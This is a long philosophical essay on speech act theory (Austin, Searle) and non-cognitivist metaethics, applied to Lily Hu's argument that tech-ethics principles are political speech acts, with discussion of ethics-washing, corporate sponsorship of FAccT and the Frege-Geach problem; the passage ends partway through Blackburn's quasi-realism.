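# Ethics as speech acts: do moral principles describe the world or express political aims, and what follows for tech ethics

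## What is a speech act, and why would ethics be one?

The first of six AI principles on Microsoft's *Principles and approach* web page is "AI systems should treat all people fairly." A speech act is an action that someone performs in saying or writing something, such as asserting, promising or demanding, and it is not obvious which of these Microsoft performs by publishing that sentence. It might be stating a moral truth, making its customers a promise, telling its engineers how to work, or calling on the rest of the industry to follow the same principle. The lines above the principle contain a pledge, "We're committed" to developing trustworthy AI, followed by an opinion, since they introduce "six principles that we believe should guide" the field.

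The choice matters because people respond differently to a report and to a demand. They can ask whether a report is true, but when they hear a demand they also ask who is making it, with what right, and what happens if nobody complies. The philosopher Lily Hu brought such political questions to the ethics of technology in 2021. Green and Pham (2021), in *Technology Ethics in Action*, the special issue that carried Hu's article, summarize the article as a call for suspicion towards moral language that evades political battles. Judging Hu's argument requires some philosophy of language and a few terms from metaethics, the study of what moral claims are.

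Microsoft's page is part of tech ethics: the principles, codes, boards, courses and research that apply the language of ethics to digital technology. Ben Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, links its rise to the scandals of the late 2010s, such as Cambridge Analytica's harvesting of Facebook users' data for political advertising. Companies responded with principles and oversight boards. Universities offered courses (one crowdsourced list has more than 300), and two academic conferences on the subject first met in February 2018. Governments from Dubai to Mexico wrote their own principles. One analysis that Green cites covers 36 prominent principles documents, with two from the earliest year it counts and 16 from 2018. Another, from 2019, found 84 documents worldwide, with fairness, transparency and privacy among the recurring themes. The surge has since ended, but it influenced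 policy. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) traces UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's AI Act back to the early principles.

### Austin's performatives

English-speaking philosophers began to study speech acts seriously only in the mid-twentieth century, and J. L. Austin did the most to get them started. Austin was White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *John Langshaw Austin*, 2012). In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the text of lectures he gave at Harvard in 1955, he challenged the assumption that a statement can only describe some state of affairs, truly or falsely. Other philosophers had already begun to suspect that "ethical propositions" might serve to vent emotion or prescribe conduct. Austin set those aside and started with everyday sentences such as "I name this ship the *Queen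 Elizabeth*" and "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow". Grammatically these look like statements, but a person who says the second one to a willing taker is making a bet rather than reporting one. Austin called such utterances performatives and contrasted them with constatives, which state something true or false.

On this first account, a performative is never false, but it can go wrong. Austin listed six conditions it must meet to go right, which philosophers now call felicity conditions. An accepted procedure with a conventional effect must exist, and the people and circumstances must suit it. Everyone involved must carry it out correctly and completely. If the procedure calls for certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must have them and act accordingly afterwards.

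Breaking any of the first four conditions produces what Austin called a misfire, where the act is not performed. He imagines walking up to a ship in the yard, smashing the bottle against it and declaring that he names it the *Mr. Stalin*. Nobody had chosen him to name it, so the ship does not acquire the name. Breaking either of the last two conditions produces an abuse, where the act is performed but is hollow.

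Austin calls a promise made in bad faith an abuse, but he holds that the speaker has still promised: "our word is our bond". He rejects the view that real promising happens inside the speaker and the words only report it, because a speaker who never meant the words could then say that no promise took place. Hippolytus, the character in Euripides, has this excuse because his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. Austin objects that the same view would excuse bigamists and people who refuse to pay their bets. So if a company's principle is a promise, evidence that the executives never intended to keep it gives the people who received it a grievance but does not cancel the promise.

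If the principle is an order, it works only if the speaker has authority over the people addressed. In another of Austin's examples, one person on a desert island tells another to go and pick up wood, and the other replies, "I don't take orders from you". Microsoft can order its own engineers to build fair systems, but it has no authority to order Google's to do so. A sentence that Microsoft meant as an instruction to the whole industry would therefore misfire, or would amount at most to a request.

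Austin thought that ethics was full of acts of this kind. He said that a great many of the actions ethics deals with are at least partly conventional or ritual, and so can fail in the same ways as a christening. Philosophers, he thought, tend to overlook this because they assume that these actions are ultimately physical movements.

In Austin's sense, a performative is an utterance that does what it names when conditions are right, as "I promise" does. The everyday sense is nearly the reverse, since a performative apology is one made for show. Green quotes an example of the everyday sense from an ethnography of Silicon Valley, according to which "performing, or even showing off" a company's seriousness about ethics becomes a more important sign of ethical practice than real changes to a product. Someone who dismisses a pledge as "merely performative" usually means that the company made the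 pledge without meaning it, which Austin would call an abuse.

### Three acts in one utterance

Austin went on to separate three things that a speaker does with a single utterance. In his example, a man says "You can't do that". His locutionary act is uttering words with a certain sense and reference. His illocutionary act is what he does in saying them. Here he protests, so his utterance has the illocutionary force of a protest. His perlocutionary act is what he brings about by saying them, and the effect may be to stop the other person or only to annoy him.

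A rough test can distinguish an utterance's force from its effect. A speaker can warn or argue by saying "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but nobody can convince a listener by saying "I convince you that". Austin called tests like this "very slippery", and they have exceptions. The distinction still holds, because we can establish that a person argued for something without knowing whether anyone was convinced.

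The same content can also be expressed with different force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the sentence "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a prediction, a command or a threat. A listener can understand the words without knowing which of these the speaker means. Readers of Microsoft's principle face much the same problem. They may also disagree about what counts as fair, but settling that question of content would not tell them whether the company had bound itself to anything.

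The effects of publishing the sentence are also separate from what the company undertook. Publication might reassure customers, embolden an engineer who wants to object to a product, or weaken a campaign for regulation, whether or not the company intended it. To identify these effects, we have to watch what people do afterwards, while we can work out what the company undertook from the words, the speaker and the setting.

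### Stating is an act too

Austin began the lectures by claiming that performatives are doings rather than sayings, and that they are happy or unhappy rather than true or false. By the end he had given up both of these sharp contrasts because neither held.

Stating passes every test for being an act. "I state that he did not do it" works the same way as "I argue that he did not do it" and "I bet that he did not do it". Statements can also fail in ways that Austin had thought only performatives could. Someone who says the cat is on the mat without believing it is insincere, like someone who makes a promise without intending to keep it. The statement that the present King of France is bald is void because there is no such king, much as a contract to sell something is void if the thing has already burnt. Sometimes people have no right to state something. Someone who declares that the next room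 holds fifty people without having looked is guessing, even if they phrase it as a statement.

Performatives, in turn, can be judged against facts more often than it first seemed. A jury's guilty verdict can be correct or incorrect, and blame can be merited or unmerited. Austin also doubted that truth is as simple as logicians make out. He thought "France is hexagonal" is good enough for a general but not for a geographer, and saw no point in insisting that it must be strictly true or false.

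Austin counted statements as acts, but he saw no necessary conflict between doing something with an utterance and the utterance being true or false. He also rejected the idea that calling a statement true is only a way of endorsing it. In his example, someone says of a bull, "I warn you that it is going to charge." The speaker has issued a warning, and it is also either true or false that the bull is going to charge. For ethics, this means that the conclusion that moral claims describe nothing does not follow merely from the fact that people do things with them. It needs a further argument, which Austin's work does not supply.

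### Searle's five classes

If every utterance is an act, it is useful to ask which kind of act it is. Austin had sketched five families of speech act, but in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* the American philosopher John Searle found no consistent principle behind them and complained that Austin had sorted English verbs instead of acts. The verb "announce" shows the problem. People announce orders, promises and reports, so an announcement is always some other act as well. In the same way, we can know that a company has published a principle without knowing which speech act it has performed.

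Searle built his own classes mainly on the point of the act, the psychological state the speaker expresses, and what he called direction of fit. He illustrated direction of fit with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows and writes down everything he takes. At the checkout the two lists are identical, but they serve different purposes. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can correct his list, because its words are supposed to match the world (word-to-world fit). The shopper who was supposed to buy bacon cannot fix his mistake by editing his list, because his purchases are supposed to match it (world-to-word fit).

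The table lists the classes, with examples from an imaginary dispute between a landlord and tenants. Searle's paper uses "representatives" for what philosophers now usually call assertives.

| Class | What the speaker does | Direction of fit | Moral example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertives | Vouches for something's being the case | Word-to-world | "The landlord cheated his tenants." |
| Directives | Tries to get the hearer to do something | World-to-word | "Stop cheating your tenants." |
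| Commissives | Takes on a future course of action | World-to-word | "I promise to repay them." |
| Expressives | Expresses a state of mind about something whose truth the speaker presupposes | None | "I apologise for cheating you." |
| Declarations | Makes something so by declaring it so | Both at once | "I release you from the rent you owe." |

Declarations differ from the other classes of speech act because a successful one makes the world fit its words by being spoken. Searle argues that the rules of language are rarely enough for this. Usually there must also be an institution, such as a church, a state or private property, in which the speaker holds the right position. A landlord can release a tenant from rent, but a stranger saying the same words can't, because property and contract exist and the debt is the landlord's to cancel. Some declarations also make claims of fact. An umpire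 who calls a player out may be wrong about what happened, but once any appeal has failed, the player is still out.

The classes are still in use. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) applies them to people's conversations with generative language systems. Direction of fit also makes the disagreement about Microsoft's principle more precise, though it doesn't settle it. Suppose a lending system rejects reliable borrowers because of where they live. People would fix the system, or say that somebody ought to, rather than cross out the principle. That makes the principle look like the shopper's list. One reply is that "should treat" never described how AI systems behave, so an unfair system does not contradict the principle. If the principle describes anything, it describes what such systems ought to do, and if it were wrong about that, crossing it out would be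 the right correction.

World-to-word fit also doesn't separate a promise from a demand. Searle wanted to merge commissives, such as promises, with directives, such as requests, but couldn't, because a promise binds the speaker while a request need not bind anyone. Some codes make clear who is bound. Green quotes one for data scientists that includes the line "I will respect human dignity", which places the duty on the person who adopts the code. The subject of Microsoft's sentence is "AI systems", which can't make promises for the company or take orders from it as an employee does, so the wording alone doesn't settle who owes what to whom.

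### Where moral philosophers divide

Metaethicists disagree about whether moral sentences describe anything. Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences express beliefs and can be true or false. Non-cognitivism is the view that they mainly express attitudes or prescriptions rather than beliefs. Its main modern form is expressivism, whose critics question how such sentences can figure in logical arguments. Moral realism is the cognitivist view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or says. A cognitivist can reject realism and hold that all moral beliefs are false, or that their truth depends on what a community accepts.

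These positions match Searle's classes only roughly. For a cognitivist, "Cheating tenants is wrong" is an assertive. A non-cognitivist thinks it mainly does something else, perhaps telling people not to cheat or expressing disapproval of those who do. Such disapproval is not quite what Searle meant by an expressive, since his typical cases are thanks and apologies. Austin's finding about the bull is compatible with both views. A tenant who says "Evicting them would be wrong" at a public meeting is protesting, and may also be saying something true.

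Any sentence that somebody seriously puts forward is a speech act, so it is almost trivially true that ethical principles are speech acts. A realist can agree without giving up any part of realism. Hu's thesis goes further, since it concerns which acts people perform when they put forward moral principles, and what makes those acts political.

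## What is the argument that ethical principles are political speech acts?

Hu's article also starts with Microsoft. At the company's 2018 developer conference, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, quoted the philosopher Hans Jonas on responsibility and asked engineers to consider "not only what computers can do but what computers should do". Hu suspects this was publicity, but asks what good the language of ethics would do even if Nadella meant every word. Her title, *Tech Ethics: Speaking Ethics to Power, or Power Speaking Ethics?*, refers to two views of the tech ethics movement. Optimists think ethicists are at last making demands of a powerful industry, while cynics think the industry has adopted their vocabulary for its own ends.

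### The charge of ethics-washing

The cynics' usual charge is ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to deflect criticism or regulation without changing conduct. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits the term to a talk Chris Marsden gave in May 2018. Wagner complains that policymakers who cannot or will not regulate technology turn to ethics as the easy option, making it "the new 'industry self-regulation'". On one conference panel, a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. DeepMind was at the centre of a scandal over the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis, and the speaker blamed the British government for it.

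Wagner has a similar complaint about the European Commission, which planned to base ethics guidelines for AI on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why it doesn't call for people to implement the rights if they already exist. When a right becomes a guideline, people have no legal recourse if a company ignores it. Adam Greenfield had been blunter in the book *Radical Technologies* (2017), which Hu quotes, calling this sort of talk a "fig leaf" that lets corporations carry on as usual.

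Critics also look at funding. Hu writes that "Tech ethics are indulgences; universities gladly sell," and lists some of the donations. Facebook gave $7.5 million to an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology named a computing college after the financier Stephen Schwarzman, who gave $350 million.

The charge is easy to apply too widely. In *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed activists, scholars and people in industry, and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics. Wagner also accepts that some ethical frameworks can be worthwhile, and offers six minimum criteria for taking one seriously. The people behind it should involve outsiders early and regularly, submit to independent oversight, and be open about how they reach decisions. They should also keep a stable list of standards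 that they can justify, avoid substituting ethics for rights, and say what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. Outsiders can check most of this, and Wagner thinks DeepMind and the Commission both fell short.

### Dependence in both directions

Hu accepts much of the charge but argues that companies and ethics groups depend on each other, whereas the usual account has companies controlling the groups. Companies need ethics to keep the public's goodwill, and ethics groups need companies' endorsement because their proposals stay relevant only if firms choose to adopt them. The groups even need the companies to keep failing. Hu writes of a "sweet-spot of crisis", bad enough to make the groups' work urgent but not so bad that the public rejects the industry's leaders and demands something more radical. She sees the same pattern in the history of human rights, arguing that human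 rights advocates relied on the approval of powerful Western governments.

Two of Hu's examples are chief executives. One is Sundar Pichai of Google, who in October 2018 defended Project Dragonfly, an internal project to build a censored search engine for China. Fortune (2018) quoted him as saying, "Today people either get fake cancer treatments or they actually get useful information." According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google CEO says tests of censored Chinese search engine turned out great* (2018), he also said that Google was "compelled by our mission" to provide information to everyone, and that China had 20 percent of the world's population. Hu sees this as a business decision that Pichai presented as a moral duty. His reason has some merit, since people with cancer do need accurate information. But Google wrote the mission that he said compelled it, and he gave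 no weight in these remarks to what the censors would remove.

Tim Cook of Apple attacked the "data industrial complex" in a speech in Brussels the same month. Hu remarks that Cook's solution was to sell people luxury devices with premium encryption. This is not quite fair to Cook, because it leaves out the political demand he made alongside the sales pitch. He pushed for American legislation with protections like those of the European Union's data protection law, as Rash (2018) reported in *Apple CEO Tim Cook Blasts Tech Privacy Practices*. Such a law would bind Apple too, though it would presumably hurt companies that rely on advertising more.

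The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, is an example of the dependence from the other side, because its campaign can win only the changes that Apple and Google are willing to make. Its co-founder Tristan Harris, formerly a design ethicist at Google, campaigned under the slogan "Time Well Spent" against products that hijack people's attention. When Apple and Google added tools for limiting phone use, Harris called them baby steps but welcomed them as the start of a "race to the top" among companies. Hu points out that companies in such a race still compete for profit, and ethics has to fit around that.

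Hu's remaining example is the conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where she has taken part as a researcher. She says that researchers there begin by wanting to make a difference and end up asking how to convince companies, which puts what companies will find agreeable ahead of what justice requires. Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023), in *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, found that companies gave 71% of the $365,000 FAccT raised from sponsors in 2022, and that sponsorship covered nearly half of its expenses. They list "conferring legitimacy" on sponsors among the risks, and FAccT's *Sponsorship Policy* acknowledges the same concern.

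Still, the organisers have turned companies away. They paused Google's sponsorship in 2021 after two of its most outspoken AI researchers left, according to Times Higher Education's *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts’ exit*, and in 2022 FAccT's steering committee voted to reject both Google and Meta. So the conference has depended on corporate money without depending on any one company. But Hu's deeper claim is about legitimacy, and replacing all corporate funding with foundation funding would not answer it. Barocas and Hildebrandt give that claim some support when they list reasons for accepting conflicted sponsors. They suggest that sponsors may take more interest in the research, which could increase its impact to the extent that impact depends on sponsors taking it up.

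Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, argue that companies' participation in the conference serves to certify their commitment to ethics. Their main case is a 2021 paper auditing software from Pymetrics, which screens job applicants. Pymetrics funded the research and set the criteria, and four of the eight authors worked there, including the chief executive. Much as Hu would predict, each side had something the other needed. The company got a peer-reviewed audit, and the academics got access to source code that outsiders can't normally see.

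People at FAccT disagree about whether the conference should accept corporate funding. At a public meeting during the 2025 conference, someone who raised concerns about it got a standing ovation. But in an online poll of the community that summer, reported in *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026), 34% of voters agreed that FAccT should refuse sponsorship from big corporations and 43% disagreed. The percentages are rough because the poll drew 128 volunteers, but they suggest the ovation was a poor guide to what members think.

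Hu's claim about companies needs updating, because OpenAI has managed without much talk of "ethics". Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, searched 424 articles that OpenAI posted on its website between December 2015 and July 2025, and found some form of the word "ethics" in only 16. In 2024, when both terms peaked, the articles mentioned ethics 7 times and safety 687 times. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in ethics-washing. That is an odd term for a company that hardly uses the word, although a company could also deflect criticism by talking about safety. Hu's thesis is therefore more plausible as a claim about responsible-sounding language in general.

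### The closing argument

On her last pages Hu moves from this diagnosis to a claim about what people do with moral principles. She doesn't set it out in steps, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Political efforts are always aspirational and never descriptive.
2. People always deploy ethical principles as speech acts, and in doing so they insist on a political end.
3. So the present trouble with tech ethics is a failure of deeds, and not only of words.
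4. When people assimilate moral principles to another logic, such as a company's commercial reasoning, they risk redefining the political project itself as well as the words.

The opening premise is about efforts, and it is true of them almost by definition. A strike tries to change something, and it makes no sense to ask whether a strike is accurate. But people state principles in sentences, and Hu needs an argument that what is true of a campaign is also true of the sentences campaigners use. Not everything people say in pursuit of an aspiration is itself aspirational. For example, patients might campaign against a hospital that gave away their records. In their leaflet, they say how many records the hospital shared and that nobody asked them first. Those sentences serve a political aim, but they are also reports that could turn out to be false. The patients may add that sharing records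 without consent is wrong. Printing that sentence on a leaflet doesn't settle whether it is more like a report or a demand. People also use principles outside politics, as when someone privately decides to keep an awkward promise.

Hu may not have meant her sentence to support so strong a claim. She wrote it while warning readers against the belief that some concepts are inherently lacking and others superior. There it probably means that a movement has to bring about a just order, rather than find one that already exists and describe it. That is plausible, and it leaves open whether moral claims can be true.

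The premise about speech acts is correct, but it doesn't show that principles never describe. A principle could be an act and also true or false every time anybody uttered it, like Austin's warning about the bull. Dudy and colleagues say that the prompts in their FAccT poll invited several speech acts, including describing, prescribing and evaluating. One participant proposed that FAccT stop giving attendees financial support. Another wrote, "Financial support to attendees is a paramount expression of our values". The researchers classed this as a descriptive statement, which it is grammatically, but in that setting it was also plainly a defence of the spending. The further step to "never a description" needs an argument of the kind that non-cognitivists offer, and Hu doesn't give one.

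Under the same premise, principles communicate a political end "that we insist on", and it matters who "we" are. Nadella and an engineer protesting against a Microsoft contract might both say that technology should respect people, but they could be insisting on quite different things. Someone who looked only at the content of the principle could miss this disagreement. Treating the principle as a speech act helps because we then ask who is speaking and what they would accept as compliance.

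The conclusion about deeds doesn't obviously follow. If speaking is itself a deed, every failure of words is also a failure of deeds, and the contrast disappears. Hu seems to be making a simpler point, that critics blame the word "ethics" for trouble that comes from what people did, or didn't do, after saying it. But that can happen with any kind of sentence. A doctor can correctly report that a patient needs antibiotics and then forget to prescribe them. So Hu may well be right about deeds, but showing it would take evidence about conduct, and a theory of speech acts adds little.

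Hu's warning about assimilation is the most valuable part of the argument. It concerns capture, in which an institution adopts a moral term and redefines it to suit its own aims. A principle gives a movement something to aim at, so people who change what counts as satisfying the principle also change what the movement is trying to get. Hu says successful capture "disciplines our ambitions for a better world". If "humane technology" comes to mean a phone with a screen-time counter, campaigners who get the counter have won by definition, and they will struggle to say what they originally wanted.

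However, not every company that adopts a principle has captured it. Hu herself says that FAccT's record proves that thoughtful research can shape companies' products, and researchers who persuade a company to fix a biased product have achieved their aim. Whether a company has captured a principle depends largely on who decides if it has done enough. Wagner's criteria on outside participation and independent oversight can therefore help identify capture, though Wagner did not design them for that purpose.

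Hu loses very little if we drop the strong reading of the argument, on which principles express political aims and never describe anything. The claim about mutual dependence concerns organisations, so it can be true whatever "ought" means. People who publish principles are still doing something political, and we can still ask what they do next. Capture is still dangerous, because people with a mistaken idea of fairness will campaign for the wrong things. But we would no longer be justified in saying that a principle can't be true or false, or that exposing the political aim behind it is enough to refute it.

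Hu may be better off without the strong reading. She complains that at FAccT, questions about "what justice requires" give way to questions about what companies will accept. This seems to presuppose that justice requires something whether or not anyone agrees to it. Expressivists have their own ways of making sense of such talk. But someone who thought that principles were only aims would have to say that the researchers had replaced one aim with another, and explain why that was a loss.

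### Why no word is doomed

Some cynics go further than Wagner and hold that ethical language in technology was always going to end up serving companies. Hu rejects this view. She thinks it ignores political circumstances, and that the historian Lynn Hunt makes the same mistake in her account of human rights, where the idea was bound to triumph once it appeared. Following another historian, Samuel Moyn, Hu argues that a movement's fate depends as much on what happens to its rivals as on its own ideas. No choice of words guarantees victory, in her view, but some slogans do work better than others, so choosing words is a matter of strategy.

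If she is right, replacing "ethics" with a tougher word will not protect a movement from capture. Green, who edited the special issue, told Hendrix (2022), in *Critical Perspectives on Ethics in Technology*, that companies can co-opt law as well. His example was a facial recognition bill in Washington State that Microsoft supported and that was much less strict than many civil rights groups wanted. This suggests that regulation is not safe from the problems Wagner finds in ethics. Santa Clara University's *When It’s About Power/Justice/Human Rights, It Is About Ethics* makes the philosophical reply that people who talk about power or justice instead are still doing ethics. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, calls the cynics' overreaction "ethics bashing".

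Hu's hope rests partly on politics outside technology. In 2021, she thought the consensus that had let companies smooth things over with good messaging was ending. She also argues that a company that adopts ethical language concedes that the public may hold its conduct to moral principles. Critics can use that concession even if the company meant only to improve its image.

Campaigners used Google's own principles against Project Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China. In June 2018 Google had published AI principles promising to avoid any technology meant to violate "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Amnesty International quoted that pledge to Google's CEO, Sundar Pichai, in *Google CEO has serious questions to answer on China censored search* (2018), and said that launching censored search in China would make such commitments "ring hollow". The campaigners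 did not have to persuade Google that human rights mattered, because Google had already said so. That December Pichai told a congressional committee that there was no plan to launch the search engine (Cox, 2018, *Google CEO says no plan to ‘launch’ censored search engine in China*). We can't safely credit the principles with this, since Google's staff were also protesting and politicians were asking questions.

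The concession is also limited. Publishing the pledge gave no one outside Google the power to decide whether the company had kept it, and Amnesty could impose no penalty beyond embarrassment. Companies can also change how they talk. OpenAI writes little about ethics on its website, so critics who want to hold it to its own words will mostly have to use what it says about safety.

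## Do moral sentences describe anything?

Hu gives no argument that ethical principles never describe anything, but non-cognitivists have been developing one since the 1930s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* traces their view to two main worries. Suppose that "wrong" in "Cheating tenants is wrong" names a property of cheating. That property would be strange, since no instrument detects it. It would also be hard to explain why people who sincerely call something wrong usually feel some reluctance to do it, when people who merely believe that cheating is common may feel none. If the sentence expresses an attitude instead of ascribing a property, both worries go away.

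### Venting, influencing and prescribing

The British philosopher A. J. Ayer reached this view from a general theory of meaning. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he held that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or if observation could bear on it. He could find no observation that would settle whether stealing is wrong, and he didn't think a definition would help. He argued, for example, that "right" can't mean "generally approved of", because people can say without contradiction that some generally approved things aren't right. Ayer concluded that moral words add nothing to the factual content of a sentence. Someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that the other person stole it, and the moral part works like a "peculiar tone of horror". "Stealing money is wrong" states nothing, and is like writing "Stealing money!!" with exclamation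 marks of a special shape that people use to show moral disapproval.

This theory, emotivism, differs from the view that moral sentences report the speaker's feelings, though the two are easily confused. Ayer used boredom to explain the difference. People can say they are bored, which may be false, or they can show it by their tone and gestures while talking about something else. He thought moral words show disapproval the way a tone of voice shows boredom, so they add nothing that could be true or false, even about the speaker.

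Ayer accepted the awkward consequence that someone who calls thrift a virtue doesn't contradict someone who calls it a vice. He concluded that people never really argue about values, only about motives, effects and other facts, hoping that agreement on the facts will bring the same feelings with it. When it doesn't, he thought, they "finally resort to mere abuse". Few philosophers now accept the theory of meaning Ayer relied on, but emotivism doesn't depend on it.

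The American philosopher Charles Stevenson wanted to allow for more disagreement. In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937) he set three requirements for any account of "good". People must be able to disagree intelligently about what is good, anyone who recognises that something is good must become more inclined towards it, and the scientific method alone must not be enough to settle what is good. Definitions based on what people want or approve of fail at least one of these tests. If "good" meant "approved by most people", for example, a vote could settle moral questions. Stevenson thought such definitions treat moral judgments as information about attitudes, when people mainly use them to change attitudes. He compared the difference to that between "describing a desert and irrigating it".

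One of Stevenson's examples is a munitions maker who declares that war is a good thing. If the man only meant that he approved of war, he wouldn't need to argue, because everyone would believe him. If he meant that most people approved, he would have to back down when it turned out that they didn't. But he might insist even harder, since he would have more minds to change. An opponent who answers that war is bad has what Stevenson called a disagreement in interest with him. Two friends have the same kind of disagreement when one wants to go to the cinema and the other to a symphony, and each tries to persuade the other. Facts such as who is starring and who is conducting can help resolve it, but facts aren't always enough. A sympathetic person and a cold one might know everything about the effects of a public dole and still disagree about whether it would be good.

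R. M. Hare, the Oxford philosopher who dominated the next stage of the debate, thought Stevenson had built the perlocutionary effects of moral language, its effects on listeners, into its meaning, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Cognitivism in Ethics*. If only effects count, a moral argument succeeds whenever it changes the listener's mind, even if the speaker used unfair means. This criticism is a little unfair to Stevenson, who distinguished a word's meaning from a speaker's purpose in using it. He thought words have a standing tendency to stir feelings, which is why "old maid" is more offensive than "elderly spinster".

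Hare's own theory, prescriptivism, centres on the illocutionary act. Someone who calls an action wrong is prescribing, or telling people what to do, whether or not anybody listens. Unlike ordinary orders, moral prescriptions cover every like case. A landlord who says a rival was wrong to keep a deposit must say the same of himself in the same circumstances, or point to a relevant difference. Hare allowed that moral and other evaluative words also describe to some extent. A person who calls a flat good usually implies it is warm and dry. But the description implied by "good" is different for flats, people and arguments, while the speaker is always commending something, so Hare treated commending as the primary part of the word's meaning.

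Prescriptivism suits published principles better than emotivism does. "AI systems should treat all people fairly" could easily be a prescription for every AI system, but it doesn't sound like an outburst of feeling. Prescriptivism would also suit Hu, since prescribing something is much like insisting on it.

### The Frege-Geach problem

Ayer, Stevenson and Hare all concentrated on people who come out and say that something is wrong. In the 1960s the British philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that people often use the word without saying any such thing. Imagine a firm that scores tenants and sells the scores to landlords, and someone who reasons as follows:

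1. If scoring people unfairly is wrong, selling the score is wrong.
2. Scoring people unfairly is wrong.
3. So selling the score is wrong.

Here "unfairly" means some factual fault in the method, such as marking people down for the street they live on, so "wrong" is the only moral word. The argument has the form modus ponens (if P, then Q; P; so Q). It is valid, so anyone who accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion has made a mistake in logic.

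Yet nobody condemns anything by stating the first premise. The firm's sales manager, who sees nothing wrong with the scores, can accept it, and so can a lawyer who hasn't made up her mind. If the meaning of "wrong" is the act of condemning, the word has that meaning in the second premise but can't have it in the "if" clause. The argument would then fail for the same reason as "Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, so feathers aren't dark", in which "light" changes its meaning.

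Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, argued that philosophers who explain the word "bad" as a device for condemning confuse calling a thing bad with predicating "bad" of it. To predicate "bad" of gambling is just to apply the word to gambling in some sentence. To call gambling bad, a speaker must also assert that it is bad. Someone who says "If gambling is bad, inviting people to gamble is bad" predicates "bad" of both activities without calling either one bad. Geach concluded that philosophers can explain condemning a thing as asserting that it is bad, but can't explain the meaning of "bad" by its use in condemning.

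In *Assertion* (1965), Geach credited the underlying point to the German logician Gottlob Frege, so the problem bears both their names. Frege had separated the content of a thought from the act of judging it to be true. A speaker who puts "if" in front of a statement no longer asserts it, but the words keep their sense. Geach agreed with the obvious reply that the same words can have different uses on different occasions, but said this doesn't help when a sentence and an "if" clause work together as premises, because the argument depends on their having the same sense. In his example, a father starts from the premise that if it is bad to do something, it is also bad to make your little brother do it. Geach remarked that the father can't be condemning the first thing he mentions, because that is "just doing a thing".

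The problem goes well beyond arguments. Schroeder (2008), in *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?*, observes that "wrong" behaves like "green" in every kind of sentence. People ask whether something is wrong, deny that it is wrong, and wonder whether it used to be wrong. If the two words have different kinds of meaning, it is surprising that the difference never appears in longer sentences.

John Searle independently made much the same objection and called the mistake the speech act fallacy. He returned to it in *Three fallacies in contemporary philosophy*, a chapter of his book *Speech Acts* (1969). Searle held that an analysis must allow that "the same word can mean the same thing" in every kind of sentence where it occurs (quoted in Hurka 1982, *The Speech Act Fallacy Fallacy*), and he thought Hare's theory fails this test. People who ask "Is this any good?" aren't commending anything, but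 they are using "good" in its usual sense.

*Meaning and Deeds* points out that nobody in the dispute, including Searle, denied that people commend things by calling them good. Searle thought the fallacy lay in treating this use of "good" as an explanation of what the word means. He had to be careful, because he did explain "promise" through the act of promising. Schroeder suggests that he would have pointed to sentences containing "not". "I don't promise to come" means that the speaker is not promising, but "This isn't good" does not mean that the speaker is not commending.

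### Replies from Hare, Blackburn and Gibbard

Hare had part of an answer before Geach wrote. Orders are neither true nor false, but they seem to have a logic. "Keep your promises" and "This is a promise of yours" together imply "Keep this promise." Hare explained this by dividing sentences into two parts. "You will take an umbrella" and "Take an umbrella" share a content, which he called the phrastic, but differ in their neustic, which marks one as a statement and the other as an order. If words such as "not" and "if" belong to the shared content, the same logic can apply to both statements and orders.

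In 1970 Hare replied directly to Searle. Someone who says "This is not green" isn't saying that the thing is green, but we don't conclude that "green" changes its meaning after "not". It contributes the same meaning to a different sentence. Hare thought "good" could work the same way, provided that its meaning depends on the act for which "This is good" is suitable, whether or not anyone performs that act.

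This meets the charge that the word must change its meaning, but it is only an outline. A full theory would have to say which act goes with each longer sentence and why the resulting arguments are valid. Schroeder notes that a rule turning every negated sentence into a promise to get married before July would also fit the outline. Hare never supplied the actual rules. The comparison with orders also fails for "if" clauses, where Geach pressed hardest, because English allows an order after "then" but not after "if".

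Later non-cognitivists mostly shifted their focus from speech acts to the states of mind that sentences express, which is why philosophers call them expressivists. The British philosopher Simon Blackburn named his version quasi-realism. He starts with attitudes and no moral facts, and tries to justify talking as realists do, including about moral truth. In 1984 he proposed that people use "if" sentences like the one about the scores to express an attitude towards a combination of attitudes. On this account, anyone who accepts the first premise disapproves of condemning unfair scoring without also condemning selling the score. If she accepts the second premise too but doesn't condemn the selling, she has the combination of attitudes she disapproves of. Blackburn called this a "fractured sensibility".

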